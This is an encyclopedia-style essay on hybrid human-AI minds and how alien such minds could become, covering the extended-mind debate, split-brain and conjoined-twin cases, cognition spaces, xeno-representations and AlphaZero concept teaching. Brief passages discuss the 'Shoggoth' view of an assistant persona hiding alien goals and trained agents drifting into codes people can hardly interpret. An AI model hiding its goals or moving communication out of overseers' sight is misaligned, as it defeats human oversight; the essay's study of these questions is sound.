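# Hybrid human-AI minds and how alien they could become

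## What a hybrid human-AI mind is

A hybrid human-AI mind is a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that share mental work so closely that it makes sense to treat the two as one thinker. People who do much of their thinking with an AI system may already form loose versions. Deeply merged versions, in which a brain and a machine work together like the parts of a single brain, exist only in speculation and thought experiments.

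The subject matters most to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making a powerful mind pursue what people want or ought to want. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) observes that discussions of alignment usually portray humans and AI systems as separate, with values and goals that someone has to bring into line. That description doesn't fit when the machine is part of the person. One hope is that a merged mind would keep the human's values and add the machine's abilities, making it powerful with decent motives. The worry is that it would come to want things the human never wanted, perhaps without noticing the change, so that the alignment problem would remain unsolved, but now within a person.

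"Values" here means what a mind pursues or avoids for its own sake, as its choices and considered judgments show. The AI system is usually a large language model, which is trained on text and answers, writes and reasons in language. The other recurring technology is the brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both.

### Three routes to a hybrid

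The most ordinary route to a hybrid mind is sustained work with an AI system outside the body. Information passes between them slowly, through the person's eyes, ears and hands, but the exchange can go on all day. People already live this way, so researchers can study it directly.

An implanted link between a brain and an AI would bypass the senses and the muscles. Some patients already have brain implants, but these do only narrow jobs, such as moving a cursor or damping a tremor. The most extreme version would be an exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the cortex that would work with the brain the way the brain's own parts work with each other.

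Gradual replacement exists only as a thought experiment, in which surgeons replace one small part of the brain after another with an artificial part that does the same job, until much of the brain is artificial. There is never an outside partner, and no single operation marks the point at which the human mind becomes a hybrid one. This would also be the hardest route to reverse. A person can close a laptop, and a surgeon can switch off or remove an implant, but taking out an artificial part that had replaced brain tissue would remove part of the mind.

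### Classes of hybrid

The route does not determine how tightly the human and machine parts are coupled, meaning how much information and control flows between them. A lonely person may attend closely to every reply from a chatbot, while a patient's implant only steadies a hand. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies hybrids by how the parts interact and gives less weight to physical attachment. It places human-AI pairs in a space with three dimensions: the cognitive complexity of the AI system, how much feedback control the human keeps over the interaction, and the depth of the exchange, meaning its richness, bandwidth and persistence. Positions in the space are relative, and the axes have no units.

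In an instrumental hybrid, the human keeps strong control, the AI is simple, and the two exchange little information. Examples include old expert systems, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and ELIZA, an early text chatbot. The human chooses from the few actions the machine can perform, and one person can run only as many machines as he or she can monitor.

In a co-operative hybrid, the human and the AI are both complex, but the exchange between them is moderate or low, as when someone uses a language model as a collaborator. Each has a set of policies, meaning the behaviours open to it, and the hybrid exists where the two sets overlap. Co-operation lasts only as long as the sets overlap, and somebody has to maintain that overlap through feedback.

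In an integrated hybrid, the AI is complex and its exchange with the person is deep, so perception, control and decision-making spread across the biological and artificial parts. This category includes future brain-computer interfaces and people in very close, constant exchange with a language model. The same software can therefore form a co-operative hybrid with one person and an integrated hybrid with another.

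Solé and colleagues divide the integrated class by how much control the human keeps. In a regulated hybrid, the person can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the coupled system does, and the tight coupling helps because corrections take effect quickly. In a dysregulated hybrid, which they call the "humanbot", the person's control has weakened but the coupling is still tight. The cause may be cognitive impairment, emotional imbalance, social isolation, or attachment to a chatbot that keeps approving. The same fast loop then amplifies errors and delusions, and *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes some delusions of chatbot users as distributed between the user and the machine. A very capable person can end up in this condition, because it comes from losing the ability to keep the interaction stable.

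The paper is inconsistent about one of the axes given above. Its main text uses human feedback control, but the caption under the drawing of the same space uses human cognitive complexity, and the main text also refers to human complexity when it describes co-operative hybrids. Control and complexity are different quantities. On the caption's axes, a regulated and a dysregulated hybrid made of the same person and the same chatbot could be at the same point. The main text's version is better because the control axis is needed to distinguish them.

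Solé and colleagues describe the AI in the co-operative class as an agent viable in its own right, but a present-day language model is hardly an agent at all by the measure they use elsewhere in the paper. They measure agency by how much a system's own choices matter for its continued existence. Formally, J(π) is the viability a system can expect to accumulate over some period if it follows the policy π, and its agency is |∂J/∂π|, the sensitivity of J to a change of policy. An animal scores high because it will die if it stops looking for food. Artificial systems score low, as they acknowledge, because people can copy, pause and restart these systems regardless of what the systems do. The co-operative class would therefore be nearly empty unless "viable" means something weaker there, perhaps just having a wide range of behaviour of one's own.

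### When a pair counts as one mind

None of this settles whether a tightly coupled pair is one mind or a mind with a very good tool. Philosophers were arguing about where a mind ends before there were useful AI assistants. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. These figures come from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who also found that players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Suppose a future player has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would agree that the implant's work is part of the player's thinking. Yet the button and the screen do the same computation,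 and the obvious difference is that they are outside the skull.

This leads to the parity principle, which holds that if we would readily count a process as thinking were it to happen in the head, then it is also part of thinking when it happens outside the head. Applied to hybrids, the argument starts with the brain implant, which is the easy case, and extends to outside devices by comparison. Anyone who accepts that an implant could be part of a mind therefore needs a reason to deny that a laptop could be too.

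Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processing to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory, they argue, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry explains his behaviour just as her memory explains hers. If Otto had a twin who was identical from the skin inwards but whose notebook wrongly listed 51st Street, the twin would have a different belief and walk to a different place.

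One objection is that Inga's link to her memory carries far more information than Otto's link to his notebook. One reply is the case of Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Lucy recalls things more slowly, but she still believes them. If that is right, a keyboard's low bandwidth is not in itself a reason to deny that a person and an outside AI form one mind.

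Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as a clear case of an extended mind because it has four features that not every notebook has. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past. They regard the fourth feature as open to argument. The same reasoning can apply to other people. A waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite dishes may hold some of the customer's beliefs about food. Clark and Chalmers add in passing that this might even be a case of extended desire, which implies that part of what a person wants could be located outside their brain.

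The best-known critics of the extended mind are Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They open with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." They argue that proponents of the extended mind commit a fallacy when they infer that something is part of a thinker because it is coupled to the thinker. The neurons that lead into a muscle are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Similarly, a rock that a person carried everywhere, used a lot and trusted implicitly would still not be part of that person's memory.

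On their view, whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process inside it. They propose that cognition involves non-derived content, which is content that doesn't come from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, but people can't decide by agreement what the firing of a given set of neurons means, if only because they can't pick out the right neurons. They add that brains process information by different principles from ordinary devices, citing as evidence that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while consumer electronics cannot.

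Machines have since learned to do all of those things, so that evidence no longer holds, although brains and language models may well still work by different principles. The test of non-derived content also gives a less clear result for a language model than for a notebook. The words it prints have conventional meanings, but its internal states formed during training, and no one assigned them meanings by convention. Adams and Aizawa present their view as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and they concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

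Others reject the charge of fallacy, including Piredda (2017) in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think the charge raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its semantic activity, that is, for what it means and claims. With a person and a notebook, plainly only the person takes that responsibility. It is less clear whether a person and a language model could take it jointly.

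### AI extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold apply this discussion to AI. They define a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element that is coupled to a thinker and improves the thinker's cognition, "such that all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when it is absent. "More than" covers atrophy, in which a person who loses the extender does worse than before they had it. They write A[E] for a person A extended by E, and distinguish this from A + E, a collaboration between two parties, and from A ← E, where the machine replaces the person.

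Translation illustrates the difference between outsourcing, internalising and extension. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the output and learns the program's techniques has internalised them, and no longer needs the program for those. Extension lies between the two. A person who knows a little of both languages works through the text with the program, giving it certain passages, noticing where it fails and correcting what makes no sense. The result is better than either could achieve alone.

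The parity principle compares an outside resource with something a brain could do, so it fails where the resource provides a wholly new capacity. Hernández-Orallo and Vold rely on other arguments for extension in those cases, and they expect extended humans to behave less predictably, "with unprecedented cognitive power and personalities". They also treat the machine's lack of autonomy as crucial, because they count a machine that pursues tasks on its own as a collaborator rather than an extension of someone's mind. This sensibly keeps responsibility with the human, but it excludes by definition any hybrid whose machine part has its own aims, which is the kind that alignment researchers have most reason to worry about.

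### Testing the criteria on three cases

An AI assistant is constantly present and easy to reach for a person who plans, drafts and checks nearly everything with it, but it fits Otto's other two features much less well. Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas the assistant keeps producing text that its user has never seen, let alone endorsed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that automatic endorsement is the main way teams of humans and AI systems go wrong, and that a well-used language model is therefore "consulted, not extended". Awkwardly, this means that a careless user fits the classical criteria better than a careful one, and the dysregulated hybrid fits them best. Automatic endorsement is reasonable for a notebook in one's own handwriting, but it is a poor requirement for hybrids whose AI can be wrong or manipulative, and the definition of an AI extender does not include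 it.

The assistant does better on the removal test, since the person's work would suffer without it. That alone proves little, because the work would also suffer in a power cut. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) acknowledges that the line between scaffolding for a mind and part of one is still disputed, but argues that some practical questions can be answered without settling it. Even if the assistant is only scaffolding, anyone who cuts off the environment a person uses for reasoning has to justify doing so.

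Split-brain patients present the reverse problem, because they start with one mind and lose connections within it. To relieve severe epilepsy that resists other treatment, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that patients seem so ordinary afterwards that the brain researcher Roger Sperry began to wonder what the bundle was for, and he started with experiments on cats and monkeys. Special tests do reveal a deficit. Each hemisphere deals largely with the opposite side of the body and of the visual field, and after a complete cut the two no longer share what they receive. A patient may be unable to name an object held out of sight in the left hand. Sperry took such findings to mean that one head held two separate conscious experiences.

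The claim that split-brain patients have two minds has become harder to defend since then. Some patients have an "alien hand" that reaches for clothes they do not want to wear. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, they experience it as a disobedient limb and report no second personality. The review adds that recent investigations question the textbook account but confirm that the operation splits visual perception. The patients' reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because speech usually depends on one hemisphere and a second mind in the other would have trouble reporting its existence. The patient group is also small and mixed. *Split-Brain* (2020) notes that surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some patients and all the bundles connecting the hemispheres in others.

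Some philosophers conclude that there are two streams of consciousness, while others hold that connections deeper in the brain preserve a single one. Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, describes a less popular position between them, on which consciousness can be partly unified, so that experiences A and B are experienced together, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. On this view, the question of how many minds there are would have no whole-number answer.

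Anyone who wants to join two systems needs to know how much connection is enough. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery with one who kept only the splenium, its rearmost part. The researchers tested vision, touch, spatial perception and language with tasks that address one hemisphere at a time, and predicted that the fourth patient would fail in particular domains. The first three showed the expected disconnection, but the fourth behaved in every domain as if his corpus callosum were whole. So a fraction of the normal link can support unified behaviour, at least in one man whose hemispheres had developed together, as a brain and a language model have not.

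Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in October 2006, are twins joined at the head. A thin band of tissue connects one girl's thalamus, a hub for signals from every sense except smell, with the other's. Their neurosurgeon named it a "thalamic bridge", as The New York Times reported in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind*. When Cochrane wrote, no one had published a thorough first-hand scientific report on the twins, and he relied on newspaper articles and on television documentaries, which tend to pick the striking moments.

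With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what Krista's eyes see, and Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Each can tell where someone is touching the other, and each controls some of the other's limbs. The twins say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests a simple test that nobody had tried, in which the twins silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment.

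He sees three ways to read the case. The twins might have a single consciousness, which he finds unlikely, since each believes she can do things the other cannot, and one can sleep while the other is awake. They might be two subjects who share some experiences, so that one and the same pain belongs to both. Or the bridge might only pass on information, so that each girl has her own pain. He concludes that no practical test could decide between the last two readings, and argues for sharing on general grounds. In his view, a content belongs where the brain processes it, rather than in one central place where everything is copied and becomes conscious. Krista's brain does much of the processing of a pain in her arm before anything reaches Tatiana, so both girls draw on a single content.

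Theorists who think consciousness depends on activity across the whole brain, or on working memory, can reply that the twins share only unconscious processing. Cochrane answers that where a content is located is separate from the process that makes it conscious. That may be right, but there is no agreed theory of consciousness to check it against.

The evidence is mixed on whether the twins share wants and feelings. Reportedly, Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista, who can taste it in her sister's mouth, tries to stop her from eating it. If so, they share the sensation but not the preference. But their mother says that she has never seen one happy without the other, and that one twin's anger makes the other angry. The twins are the closest recorded case to coalescence, the joining of previously separate minds through direct connections, although their minds were never separate.

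### A working definition

Two people can share sensations and still differ on whether they like ketchup, so it is better to ask which functions a pair shares than whether the pair is one mind. A hybrid human-AI mind is a human and an AI system coupled so closely that they share perceiving, remembering or deciding. They share a function if information and control flow both ways while it is going on, and if it fails or changes markedly when either drops out. They need not have a single consciousness, the human need not trust the AI uncritically, and the AI may have aims of its own. Sending a novel to an AI for translation does not create a hybrid mind. A person who reaches most decisions in a running exchange with a language model forms a loosely coupled hybrid with it, but tightly coupled hybrids do not exist yet.

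## What makes a mind alien

A human-AI pair can count as a hybrid mind and still amount to an ordinary person who works faster. A mind is alien if its abilities, concepts, organisation, experience or values are far outside the human range. These can vary separately, so a mind may be very strange in one respect and familiar in the others.

Abilities are the easiest to compare, because people and machines can attempt the same task. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) describes running DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns Atari video games from scratch. It reached or passed human level in many of them. While it was learning *Space Invaders*, its gunship flickered about uselessly for hours, and unlike a human player, it had no grasp of the game in terms of objects and rules. Its eventual scores were very high but on the same scale as a person's. An otherwise ordinary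 mind can also have an extreme ability, as the Tetris player with the implant does.

Concepts are the distinctions a mind uses to sort the world. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Russian has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). English speakers can see the difference even without those words. A mind with alien concepts would rely on distinctions that people do not draw at all.

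Organisation covers how the parts of a mind work together and how its activity unfolds in time. Language models use language in familiar ways, but their organisation is strange, as Shanahan (2025) explains in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a separate computation for each. Its operators could stop it for a year between two tokens and still get the same text. Nobody can pause a human brain like that, and if they could, events around the person would carry on in the meantime. Shanahan considers these systems more exotic than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies and share our biological heritage. The Hogan twins are a human example of strange organisation with familiar behaviour. They disagree about ketchup as any sisters might, though hardly anyone else's brain is organised like theirs.

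The standard example of alien experience comes from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). A zoologist could learn everything about how bats locate insects by echo and still be unable to imagine what it is like for the bat. An alien mind might also lack parts of human experience. Shanahan's 2018 talk raises the possibility of an AI that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so claims about the experience of actual machines have the weakest support.

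Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes an otherwise normal man with alien values. He cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt. Some people suspect that language models have strange values behind a familiar manner. Pierucci and colleagues describe the "Shoggoth" view, on which the friendly assistant is a role played by an underlying agent whose own goals could be alien or inscrutable. This hypothesis is at one end of a range, and at the other is the view that the assistant's character explains the behaviour and ordinary psychological terms describe it well enough.

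In a hybrid, likewise, strange abilities or a strange organisation would not show whether the person's values had survived.

### Maps of possible minds

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman introduced the idea of a space of possible minds in a 1984 paper, which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected many divisions, and wrote that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy." He proposed surveying what different people, animals and machines can do, then explaining which mechanisms give them those abilities. Sloman told Ball that the paper had largely been ignored, but several AI researchers now say it had a catalytic effect.

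Later writers used the same idea to argue that humans occupy very little of the space. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes a description by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which all humans fit into a tiny circle in one corner of a map. A larger but still tiny circle holds all biological life, and the rest of the map is minds in general. The map sits within a larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection because it builds complicated machinery without having a mind. Yudkowsky has also drawn an ellipse around the human dot for transhuman minds, which is presumably where most hybrids would go.

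Yampolskiy tries to prove things about the space of possible minds. He treats every mind as a program that would show intelligence if run in a suitable body or environment. A program is a string of binary digits, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. He then argues that there are infinitely many minds. If a mind's favourite number is N, a copy whose favourite number is N + 1 is a different mind, and one can repeat this step forever.

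The proof works if one accepts his way of counting, but it shows little about how strange minds can be. Starting from one human mind, it yields infinitely many minds that differ only in their favourite number. It also doesn't show which minds anybody is likely to build, because engineers don't pick programs at random and a hybrid would begin with a particular person.

Yampolskiy's argument that some minds are beyond human understanding has a similar weakness. He argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it could never fully understand a mind that has far more. This is true if full understanding means having a separate mental state for each state of the other mind. But by that standard, we also couldn't fully understand a counter with enough digits, even though a child can learn to predict what it will do next. Elsewhere in the paper, he proposes a more useful standard: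 one mind understands another's function if it can accurately predict the other's output. Under this standard, a larger number of states does not in itself prevent understanding.

Shanahan's 2025 paper places minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is at the bottom of both. The region for beings with a high capacity for consciousness and very little likeness to humans is empty, and he calls it the void of inscrutability. To explain why it is empty, he imagines something whose behavior is as complex as a human society's but completely incomprehensible to us. We can't conceive of a way to share a world with it and get to know it. We may be tempted to think that it might be conscious in a way closed to us, or might not be conscious, and that we could never find out which.

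Shanahan rejects this way of thinking. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, he holds that the word "conscious" gets its use from life among other embodied beings and does not apply to something truly inscrutable. If such a thing belongs on the diagram at all, he would place it down beside the brick, though for a different reason. He puts language models at the edge of the void because only their language is so human. He also calls the diagram philosophically problematic and says its purpose is purely rhetorical.

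Many readers will feel that Shanahan has changed the subject. If there is a fact about whether the inscrutable thing suffers, it could suffer even if we had no use for the word. Shanahan would reply that this supposed fact is an illusion produced by language. No experiment can settle the dispute. Hybrids are less exposed to this problem, at least early on, because a hybrid would start as someone with a body, a past and friends. Other people would therefore have ways of being with it before it became hard to understand.

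### Why some regions are empty

Solé and colleagues place existing systems in three cognition spaces. Besides the space of human-AI pairs, they draw one for living things and devices without a nervous system, whose axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The third is for animals with neurons together with artificial agents, and its axes are agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions between agents. In each space, the known cases form clusters with large empty regions between them, and Solé and colleagues ask why those regions are empty.

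Solé and colleagues give several reasons why a region might be empty. A combination of traits may be physically impossible or unstable, or the traits may depend on each other so that one cannot be high while another is low. Evolution may never have reached the region, because history, energy costs and ecology restrict it to a narrow set of designs. Laboratory researchers also favour materials and timescales they know how to handle. Solé and colleagues suspect that much of the empty space among systems without neurons is open to new designs, particularly ones that put living matter into an artificial structure.

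The gap in the neural space is along the agency axis. Machines cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, because their survival hardly depends on what they do. Solé and colleagues want to fill this gap with hybrids that combine artificial computation with biological constraints. A successful hybrid would be a capable machine whose survival depends on what it does, which would make it more worrying for alignment than today's machines.

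One gap closed when language models arrived. For decades before that, there were almost no examples of people having rich conversations with a cognitively complex machine, because the technology didn't exist. The other gaps may not close, though. Synthetic biologists have found that genes they add to a cell can set off unexpected or even lethal responses, since the cell's networks evolved by tinkering and weren't designed to take new parts. Solé and colleagues expect similar difficulties with engineered neural systems.

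The method can't easily distinguish a region of impossible minds from an unexplored one. The axes have no units, so the size of a gap means nothing, and a different choice of axes could make the gap disappear. Repeated failures to build a kind of mind, together with an explanation for them, would be much better evidence that it is impossible.

### Ideas people could grasp and distinctions they could not

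Some of the minds in those gaps might think in terms that people do not have. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish this from other things people mean when they call an AI system alien. A system may have superhuman abilities that people can still recognise and measure, or goals that nobody intended but anyone can describe. It may also come up with ideas that human researchers would probably have missed. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on an "alien space of science", meaning research directions that make sense but that existing research communities are unlikely to propose. Once someone states such an idea, scientists can understand, test and use it.

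A language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides behaviour, and representations of such distinctions have been called xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can relate to their own concepts, then the xeno-representations are X = M \ H, the part of M outside H.

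A mind could be alien if it used concepts that people can't build from their own. A hypothetical example is a feature inside an AI model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person would say that all of these involve a broken expectation, but the model might be grouping them by a more exact relation, for which "broken expectation" is only a rough translation. A mermaid is not alien in this sense, because anyone who understands women and fish can understand a mermaid.

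Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with an argument about infinite sets. If a network has infinitely many possible internal states, there are uncountably many ways to divide them into two groups. There are only countably many finite descriptions, so some divisions have no description. Real networks have finitely many states. With N states there are 2^N divisions, and most would take far too long to describe. But the same argument applies to the positions of a pendulum, which has no concepts. Nearly all the divisions are arbitrary and useless to a network. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions that people lack.

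Such experiments are possible because researchers can identify a representation without interpreting it. They can find where it occurs, measure when it is active, change it, and record how the model's behaviour changes. A candidate xeno-representation would have to appear reliably across contexts and affect the model's behaviour when altered, while every attempt to interpret it gave weak or unstable results. All examples so far are hypothetical. Pierucci and colleagues add that most interpretability research starts from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and looks for it inside the model. These methods would mostly find familiar concepts even if a model also contained many unfamiliar ones.

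A lot depends on what "adequate" means. People learn new concepts, and a distinction that nobody can express today may be in textbooks in ten years. Failing to interpret a representation is therefore evidence that people lack the concept now, but much weaker evidence that they could never acquire it. A hybrid mind would make the line even harder to draw. If someone's thinking relied on part of the model's representation, that person might use the distinction correctly but be unable to explain it to anyone else.

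### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson gave reasons to doubt that anyone could make sense of a mind whose concepts were completely inaccessible to us.

1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language. A scheme wholly different from ours would therefore belong to speakers whose language we could not translate.
2. To count as a scheme at all, it must either organise the world or fit it. Organising requires a number of separate things to organise, as one tidies a cupboard by arranging what is in it, and if the speakers pick out the same things as we do, then some translation is possible.
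3. A scheme that fits the world, or fits all the evidence, is just one that is largely true. So a wholly different scheme would be largely true but untranslatable.
4. We do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, a theory of truth for German has to give results such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the German sentence.
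5. The idea of a language that is largely true but untranslatable therefore makes no sense. Any evidence that we could never interpret some activity would also be evidence that it was not language.

To extend his argument from languages to minds, Davidson needs the premise, which he defended elsewhere, that a creature can have beliefs only if it can interpret the speech of others. Anyone who thinks that dogs have beliefs will reject this premise, and the argument establishes nothing about creatures without language.

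Davidson also considered partial failures of translation. To interpret someone's words, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our standards, since otherwise we could not work out what they are talking about. We can then treat any remaining difference as one of belief or one of concept, and he thought that nothing would settle which it was. This argument bears more directly on Pierucci and colleagues, because language models are mostly easy to interpret and the question is about the differences that remain.

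The best-known reply is Nagel's, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people never develop beyond the mental age of nine and cannot understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, a philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that there was nothing of the kind to understand. We might be in the same position relative to some other mind. This reply challenges the fourth premise. Even if our grasp of truth depends on our language, it doesn't follow that what is true, or what others can think, is limited in the same way.

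The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that learning a language is different from translating it. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he noted that historians learn to use the terms of an abandoned theory even when modern vocabulary has no equivalents. If so, someone could understand a mind by learning its language, even if that language couldn't be translated into their own.

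Davidson himself considered a chain of translators, in which we could translate Saturnian and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian, although we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He answered that we could not tell whether what the Saturnians were doing with Plutonian was translation. That answer is less convincing when the links in the chain are people who have gradually merged with machines. Each could vouch for the next, and the earlier ones could check much of what they were told. Some trust would still be necessary at the far end, where a person who had changed a great deal might sincerely vouch for a mistaken translation.

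Research on the internal states of neural networks provides a kind of evidence that Davidson did not consider. Researchers who can locate an internal state and show what it does have grounds for thinking that it represents something before they can say what. To distinguish a representation from a mere mechanism, they would still need some account of how that state tracks the world. Davidson's argument is strongest as a claim that we would have trouble recognizing a wholly alien mind as a mind, but that is a poor reason to think that none could exist.

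### Reasons to expect common ground

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a reason to expect minds with different origins to share some concepts. His argument in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) has two premises. The first is that every intelligent creature has limited time, space and materials, so it has to look for solutions that use little of them. The second is that simple solutions are sparse, meaning that two simple processes that do similar things will usually be the same. A creature that tries simple ideas before complicated ones will therefore find the same few useful ideas as other intelligent creatures, and Minsky's main example is arithmetic.

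He had some evidence for this. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he examined the smallest possible computing machines one after another. Of the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps endlessly. The few that did anything interesting all did the same form of counting.

The argument works well for arithmetic, and probably for ideas such as cause or exchange. It weakens as ideas get more complicated, because complicated problems tend to have many solutions that are about equally efficient. It also gives little reason to expect shared values, since two minds can agree about how to count and still disagree about what is worth having. Yampolskiy cites Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

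In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin argues that all active agents have loops of perception and action directed at goals, can suffer damage, depend on unreliable parts, and see the world from a limited point of view. He thinks this common ground is enough for very different beings to live alongside each other. That seems too optimistic, since lions and gazelles share all of these traits and lions still prey on gazelles.

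Neural networks allow some direct tests of convergence. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, they tend towards a single statistical representation of reality, even when trained on different tasks and kinds of data. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) reports one such test on text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into lists of numbers. The method learned to translate one model's numbers into another's without any matched examples. This would be impossible if the models had organised their material in unrelated ways.

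Gröger, Wen and Brbić have challenged the strongest version of the hypothesis. Pierucci and colleagues report that the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker when they corrected the usual similarity measures for model size. They still found agreement about neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to which others, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, two models may both place cats near dogs but differ in how they place the animals as a group relative to furniture.

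We can learn little about minds in general from these results, because the models tested learned from human writing or from pictures that people took, so their agreement may come from us. Smell is a more independent case. Pierucci and colleagues describe a learned map of odours, built from the structure of molecules, that predicts responses in the receptors, brains and behaviour of distantly related animals. Even so, agreement between machines does not imply agreement with people, since two systems can converge on a distinction that humans lack.

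There is also evidence that AI systems drift away from human concepts when they only need to communicate with each other. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents trained together on a task developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could hardly interpret. In other experiments, agents started with ordinary human language, which drifted once they were rewarded only for completing the task. The code can also change the agents' internal representations, so that they more strongly represent whatever the code marks. A person and an AI system that adapted to each other for years might develop something similar, though in that case one human would understand it. Nobody has shown this happening yet.

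### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers the best test so far of whether people can learn a concept that a machine found without them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside its network and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

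Researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal states and searched for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it seemed new and was teachable. They counted it as new if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did, and as teachable if another network improved after training on positions that illustrated it.

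The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. They learned from examples without being given verbal definitions of the concepts.

The result supports the idea that some of a superhuman system's concepts are new to people but learnable. Four players are too few to show how large or common the effect is, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice with unusual positions. The filter for teachability is a more important limitation here. Schut and colleagues reasonably used it to find concepts worth teaching, but it removed those that might have been beyond human reach, so the study can't show how many of those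 there are. The players also shared the board, the rules and the aim of winning with AlphaZero, and people might have less in common with a mind that had alien concepts in some other area.

### Why a hybrid need not lie halfway

A grandmaster who has learned from AlphaZero is still well within the human range. If a person and a machine were coupled much more tightly, there is no general reason to expect the pair to end up somewhere between the two. In spaces without units, like those of Solé and colleagues, "halfway" is not defined.

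When a trait can be measured, the hybrid's result depends on how its two parts interact, so it can differ from the average of the two. Suppose a person gets 10% of answers wrong and a machine gets 20% wrong, an average of 15%, and their errors are independent. If each reliably catches the other's mistakes, an error survives only when both are wrong, which happens 2% of the time. If a mistake by either one spoils the joint answer, the pair fails 28% of the time.

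Solé and colleagues give a biological example in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell that grows as a network of tubes. Left to itself, it spreads irregularly towards food. In a maze with food at certain points, it settles into short and efficient routes. They model this by supposing that the mould's network tends to minimise the cost

½ Σ (L / D) Q²,

added up over all the tubes, where L is the length of a tube, D is how easily it carries fluid, and Q is the flow through it. What flows into each junction must also flow out, except where there is food. Long or narrow tubes with a lot of flow are expensive, so the network comes to rely on short, wide ones. The walls hold no information about the best route and only restrict where the mould can grow. The solution comes from the two together, and it would be odd to describe it as halfway between a mould and a wall.

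A hybrid can also closely resemble one of its parts. Researchers have added small robots to groups of insects, using chemical cues and movements that led the insects to accept them. The mixed groups made decisions by the same process as groups of insects alone, but the robots could change the outcome even when they were in the minority. An observer who looked only at how the group was organised would have taken it for an ordinary group of insects and missed the robots' influence.

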